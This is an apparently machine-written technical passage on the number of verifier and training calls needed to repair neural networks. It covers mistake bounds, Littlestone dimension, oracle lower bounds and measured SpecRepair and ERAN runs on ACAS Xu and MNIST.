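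On a grid with r points in each of d dimensions, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of points, which is d ln r. Doubling the number of input dimensions therefore doubles the rounds but squares the evaluations per round. A five-dimensional box with 100 points per dimension needs about 4,600 rounds and 4.6 × 10^13 evaluations. A processor that performs ten trillion multiplications per second would finish in about 17 hours, and the weights on the grid points would take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. A sixth dimension would raise the time to almost three months. Both times exclude the training calls.

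Strong convexity helps most when ε is small. With G = 10, D = 1 and μ = 1, the learner needs about 4,700 rounds instead of 10,000 at ε = 0.1, and about 60,000 instead of a million at ε = 0.01. But the violations in last-layer repair are linear or piecewise linear, so they are not strongly convex. Adding a penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ_1‖², where θ_1 is the starting network, makes them strongly convex but changes the best achievable value by up to μD²/2. Keeping that change to at most ε/2 requires μ ≤ ε/D², which brings the bound back to order (DG/ε)², with an extra logarithmic factor.

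### Counterexamples as mistakes

Another way to bound the number of verifier calls is to count each counterexample as a mistake by the learner. In 1988, Dana Angluin described a learner who proposes a hypothesis about an unknown rule and a teacher who either accepts it or returns an input on which it is wrong. She called such a proposal an equivalence query. An early-exit verifier responds to a network in the same way. So a learner that makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of inputs reaches a safe predictor after at most M counterexamples and M + 1 verifier calls. This bound does not depend on ε or on convexity.

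The halving algorithm is the simplest such learner. Suppose there are N candidate networks for a two-way decision and at least one of them is safe.

1. Propose the majority vote of all remaining candidates.
2. If the verifier finds no counterexample, stop.
3. Otherwise at least half of the candidates are wrong at the counterexample. Discard them and return to step 1.

Each counterexample eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the verifier returns at most log2 N counterexamples. In the earlier example of a million networks, where one is safe and the others each fail at a different input, halving needs no counterexamples. At most one candidate is wrong at any input, so the first majority vote is safe.

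A learner that instead proposes any single network consistent with the counterexamples so far may need N − 1 counterexamples. The ordinary repair loop works this way, although it prefers consistent networks with low J.

An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters. At 32 bits each, they have 2^425,760 possible settings, so halving needs at most about 426,000 counterexamples. Treating networks as the same candidate if they differ only in the order of their hidden units would lower this bound by about 1,300. Proposing consistent networks one at a time could require so many counterexamples that the count would have about 128,000 digits.

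Nobody can compute a vote over that many networks, and the verifier would have to analyse the whole vote as one predictor. Drawing one remaining candidate at random is simpler, but it works only against an opponent who cannot see the draw, and a verifier can. If a share p of the candidates is wrong at the next input, the draw is wrong with probability p, and the number of candidates is multiplied by 1 − p, which is at most e^(−p). The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ln N, or about 295,000 here.

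With five advisories, plurality voting weakens the bound because the forbidden advisory can win with only a fifth of the votes. Each counterexample may then remove only a fifth of the candidates, which raises the limit for ACAS Xu to about 1.3 million. For rules that forbid "clear of conflict", voting first on whether to turn ensures that each counterexample again removes at least half of the candidates.

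When the violation is convex in the parameters, a single network can replace the vote. A counterexample for θ then rules out every network on one side of a plane through θ, because the violation at that input is at least as high there as at θ. If θ is the centre of gravity of the remaining candidates, the plane removes at least 1/e of their volume, about 37%, by a theorem of Branko Grünbaum. Suppose the search starts in a ball of radius R that contains a ball of safe networks of radius r. With d parameters, the verifier can return at most d ln(R/r)/0.459 counterexamples before the remaining volume would be too small to hold the safe ball.

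In the last-layer example, with 255 parameters, G = 10, D = 1 and a margin of 0.5, every network within 0.05 of the solution is safe. The centre-of-gravity bound is then about 1,700 counterexamples, compared with 400 for gradient descent. With a margin of 0.05, the gradient-descent bound rises to 40,000 and the centre-of-gravity bound to about 2,900. However, computing a centre of gravity in 255 dimensions is hard. The ellipsoid method replaces the remaining region with an ellipsoid, whose centre is easy to find, but its bound is much larger, about 400,000 for a margin of 0.5. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) describes an algorithm of this kind for linear classifiers that have to withstand attacks.

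### Bounds with a perfect attack oracle

The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an opponent can force more precisely than log2 N. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with an input at each branching point and the answers yes and no on its two branches, in which every path from root to leaf matches the answers of some network in the class. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more mistakes than this dimension, which is at most log2 N.

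The Littlestone dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension. For example, a class of 2^32 classifiers on a line, each answering "yes" up to its own threshold and "no" beyond it, has VC dimension 1. Its Littlestone dimension is 32, because an opponent can keep choosing an input in the middle of the remaining thresholds.

Montasser and colleagues study binary classifiers that must keep the right label when an attacker changes the input. A perfect attack oracle receives a predictor and a labelled example, and either confirms that no allowed change fools the predictor or returns one that does. The oracle is an early-exit verifier for the region around that example. Their simplest algorithm calls the oracle on each of m examples in turn, gives every counterexample to an online learner, and repeats until a full pass finds none.

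Every pass except the last contains at least one mistake, so if the learner makes at most M mistakes, the algorithm needs at most M + 1 passes and m(M + 1) oracle calls. The same bound applies to repair with m regions if the candidates include a safe classifier. With ten regions and M = 32, the bound is 330 verifier calls.

The rest of the analysis covers how well the classifier does on new examples from the same source. In the table, L is the Littlestone dimension, v is the VC dimension, and v* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. The orders omit logarithms and the dependence on the permitted error.

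| Setting | Examples | Oracle calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A perfectly robust classifier exists, simple algorithm | L | L² |
| A perfectly robust classifier exists, majority vote | v·v*² | L times an exponential in v²·v*² |
| No perfect classifier, up to twice the lowest possible error | L | L² |
| No perfect classifier, close to the lowest possible error | v·v*² | L times an exponential in v²·v*² |

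A majority vote thus needs fewer examples but may take vastly more oracle calls.

Montasser and colleagues also prove that the number of calls must depend on the Littlestone dimension. If a class contains k thresholds, some attack set forces every learner to make at least ½ log2(k − 1) calls, which is about 16 for the 2^32 thresholds. The lower bound that holds for every class is much weaker, at only about two calls even for a Littlestone dimension of 426,000.

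In their proof, the learner does not know the attack set and must use the oracle's answers to identify it among many possible sets. In repair, the learner knows the region X and the allowed outputs, so with unlimited computing power it could find a safe network without calling the verifier. The lower bound matters for repair when the learner can access the rule only through the verifier, for example when a simulator reports collisions but nobody has written the rule down.

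A learner that makes few mistakes may still need a lot of computation. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) note in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* that even one round of the Standard Optimal Algorithm is intractable in general, because it requires computing the Littlestone dimensions of subclasses. A learner that accesses the class only through a training oracle can avoid that computation, but in the worst case its number of mistakes grows exponentially with the Littlestone dimension.

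### Lower bounds and whether they apply to repair

The bound for the gradient-descent learner is the best possible in general. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed the standard argument for this. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, all starting at zero, and must stay within distance 1 of the start. There are 100 inputs, and the violation at input i is the value of parameter i. The best solution sets every parameter to −0.1, which gives a worst-case violation of −0.1.

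Each verifier call reveals the gradient for one input, and that gradient involves only one parameter. After fewer than 100 calls, a learner that moves only along the gradients it has seen still has some parameter at zero, so its worst-case violation is at least 0.1 above the best possible. With D = G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound in the table is 100. Adding a tiny constant to every violation turns each untouched input into a counterexample, which shows that the margin bound is also nearly tight.

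This lower bound applies to repair by gradient steps. It also applies to the ordinary repair loop when J is the distance from the original parameters, because retraining then changes only the parameters involved in the counterexamples. It doesn't apply to a learner that uses the whole specification, because such a learner could lower all 100 parameters at once.

In 1999, Philip Klein and Neal Young proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound for multiplicative weights. It applies to methods that repeatedly call an oracle on weighted constraints and average its answers. On some problems, every such method needs on the order of ρ(ln m)/ε² calls, where ρ is the width, a measure of how far a single answer can exceed a constraint's limit.

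Their proof uses random games, and a simple calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each network fails at each of m inputs. In a mixture of k networks, about half fail at a typical input, but at the worst input the share exceeds one half by about √(ln m/(2k)). Reducing this excess to ε takes about (ln m)/(2ε²) networks, and at least that many training calls, since each call supplies one network. For a million inputs and ε = 0.1, this is about 690, a quarter of the 2,760 rounds above. Klein and Young showed that the number of calls still grows at this rate even if the networks and their weights are chosen cleverly.

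The lower bound applies to repair methods that build a mixture when no single network is safe. If some network satisfies every specification, mixing is unnecessary, and the argument doesn't show that a long run is needed. The bound also doesn't apply to a loop that returns its latest network.

Hazan and Koren's 2016 result, which rules out oracle-efficient algorithms for arbitrary zero-sum games, also gives a lower bound on the total work. Suppose each player has N options and can compute a best response to any mixture in one step, as a perfect training oracle and a perfect verifier for mixtures could. Approximating the value of the game still takes on the order of √N steps in general, up to logarithmic factors. That is about 100,000 steps with ten billion options per player, and far more than any computer could run with one option for every ACAS Xu parameter setting.

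But the hard games have no structure a learner could exploit, whereas two networks with similar weights usually behave similarly. The result is therefore a reason to use gradients and convexity where they are available, but it doesn't prove that repairing a particular network takes that long.

Attias and colleagues (May 2026) studied a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels for T inputs and can access its class of classifiers only through a training oracle, which returns the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled list. If the learner retrains rarely, making Q oracle calls with Q much smaller than √T, some opponent can force an expected regret of order T/Q. This holds even for classes with Littlestone dimension 1, and even if the opponent can't see the learner's random draw.

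The average regret therefore cannot fall faster than about 1/Q in this range. An average of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 training calls or more, however many inputs arrive. With a fixed number of calls, regret grows linearly with T. Ordinary repair retrains after every counterexample, so Q is about T and the bound does not restrict it. The bound does apply to a loop that collects many counterexamples between retraining runs and treats the trainer as a black box. Gradient descent on a convex violation makes no training calls, but it has direct access to the parameters, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

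Attias and colleagues also reduce the number of calls that suffice for nearly optimal regret to about T^(v+1), where v is the VC dimension. Their oracle only has to report whether some classifier in the class exactly fits a list of labelled examples. The algorithm keeps a list of possible label sequences and drops each one as soon as the oracle rules it out. With T = 1,000, the bound is about a million calls for v = 1 and about 10^33 for v = 10. Neural networks usually have much larger VC dimensions, so for them the bound is only of theoretical interest.

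### Approximate oracles

Oracle errors use up part of the tolerance, because an error of δ in a method's oracle adds δ to its final bound, as in the earlier proofs. For multiplicative weights over specifications, errors in both the training oracle and the verifier add to the bound.

Suppose the user wants a total error of 0.1 and the training oracle's error is 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for regret, so four specifications need about 1,110 rounds instead of 277. If the oracle's error is 0.1 or more, no number of rounds is enough.

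An early-exit verifier does not limit δ, so methods that average worst-case violations lose their guarantee. The margin bound and the mistake bounds still hold with an early-exit verifier or a falsifier, because any counterexample is enough for them. Montasser and colleagues prove correspondingly that even an imperfect attacker cannot succeed more times than the learner's mistake bound allows. The user can therefore run a falsifier until it stops finding counterexamples and use a verifier only at the end.

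A training oracle that misses a solution is more damaging to the mistake bounds. If retraining cannot satisfy the listed counterexamples, the loop stops, however many candidates remain. If the verifier returns "unknown", the loop has neither a counterexample nor a proof. The user can allow more time, split the region or treat the case as a failed repair.

### Measured repair runs

Boetius and colleagues compared an optimal verifier with an early-exit one by running ERAN in two modes. ERAN combines bounds on the network with an integer-programming solver, and its optimal mode has to search the whole tree of cases. They also tried two falsifiers: BIM, which follows gradients from ten random starting points, and SpecAttack, which uses a global optimiser. They ran each falsifier until it found no more counterexamples, then switched to the early-exit verifier.

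The table shows how many cases each method repaired. The time limit was three hours per case for ACAS Xu and MNIST and one hour for the smaller networks.

| Task | Cases | Optimal verifier | Early-exit verifier | BIM first | SpecAttack first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, distant-intruder rule | 34 | 28 | 34 | – | 34 |
| MNIST, robustness around 25 images at once | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
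| Particle collisions, robustness around 10 inputs at once | 100 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Database index, first-stage network | 50 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

On the ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, the optimal verifier needed fewer repair steps more often than not, but each call took longer, and early exit was faster overall in most cases. The optimal verifier's failures on these two tasks were timeouts. On the smaller networks, the methods differed because retraining could sometimes remove the counterexamples found by one method but not those found by another. Bounds on the number of rounds do not cover this kind of failure.

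BIM found counterexamples on the MNIST network about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier, and its counterexamples could have larger violations. Starting with BIM was fastest in 70% of the MNIST cases, using only the early-exit verifier was fastest in 26%, and the optimal verifier was never fastest. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples, so Boetius and colleagues reported only SpecAttack there. SpecAttack found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier, but this did not always make the whole repair faster, because it sometimes led to more repair steps or to slower verifier calls at the end.

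These runs used the retraining method from an earlier tool, *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021). It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for each counterexample and doubles the penalty's weight if the counterexample remains after training. SpecRepair searches for counterexamples with SpecAttack and calls the verifier only when the search finds nothing, so it typically needs one verifier call per repair.

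SpecRepair's median repair time was 573 seconds for the ACAS Xu networks, 164 seconds for an MNIST network that had to be robust around a single image, and 4,270 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network. It repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases. Six others reached the three-hour limit, and in two the verifier returned "unknown". A competing tool, nRepair, repaired 29 cases in a median of 10 seconds, but the networks it repaired gave the original advice on a median of 87.6% of test inputs, compared with 99.5% for SpecRepair. A method that computed new weights directly with a verifier repaired none before the time limit.

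Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that using the worst counterexample from the search led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first. The later comparison of verifiers seems to show the opposite, but its worst counterexamples came from an exhaustive search. A quick search for a large violation can keep much of the reduction in repair steps without the long verifier calls.

Verification competitions give a rough idea of how long a call takes with current tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that each set of test problems had a total time limit of six hours. If a set contained all 171 combinations of rule and network from the *Reluplex* table, calls could average at most about 126 seconds, and many finish sooner. The 2025 competition gave no bonus for finishing early.

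The winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe. It ran on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory and can process tens of thousands of pieces of the input region at once. In 2025 its developers added a method that discards parts of these pieces early, which they report cut total running time by more than half on one family of control problems. In the competition, a verifier only has to determine whether a violation exists. Finding the worst violation takes longer, as in the ACAS Xu runs.

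At 126 seconds per call, about 85 verifier calls fit in a three-hour repair, even if retraining takes no time. The last-layer example with a margin of 0.5 could need up to 400 counterexamples, which would take 14 hours to find. The 4,600 verifier calls for ten rules would take almost a week, and the 10,000 rounds of gradient descent at ε = 0.1 would take about two weeks. Running the ten rules on separate machines would shorten their verifier calls to about 16 hours, but the gradient descent rounds must run in sequence because each step uses a new counterexample.
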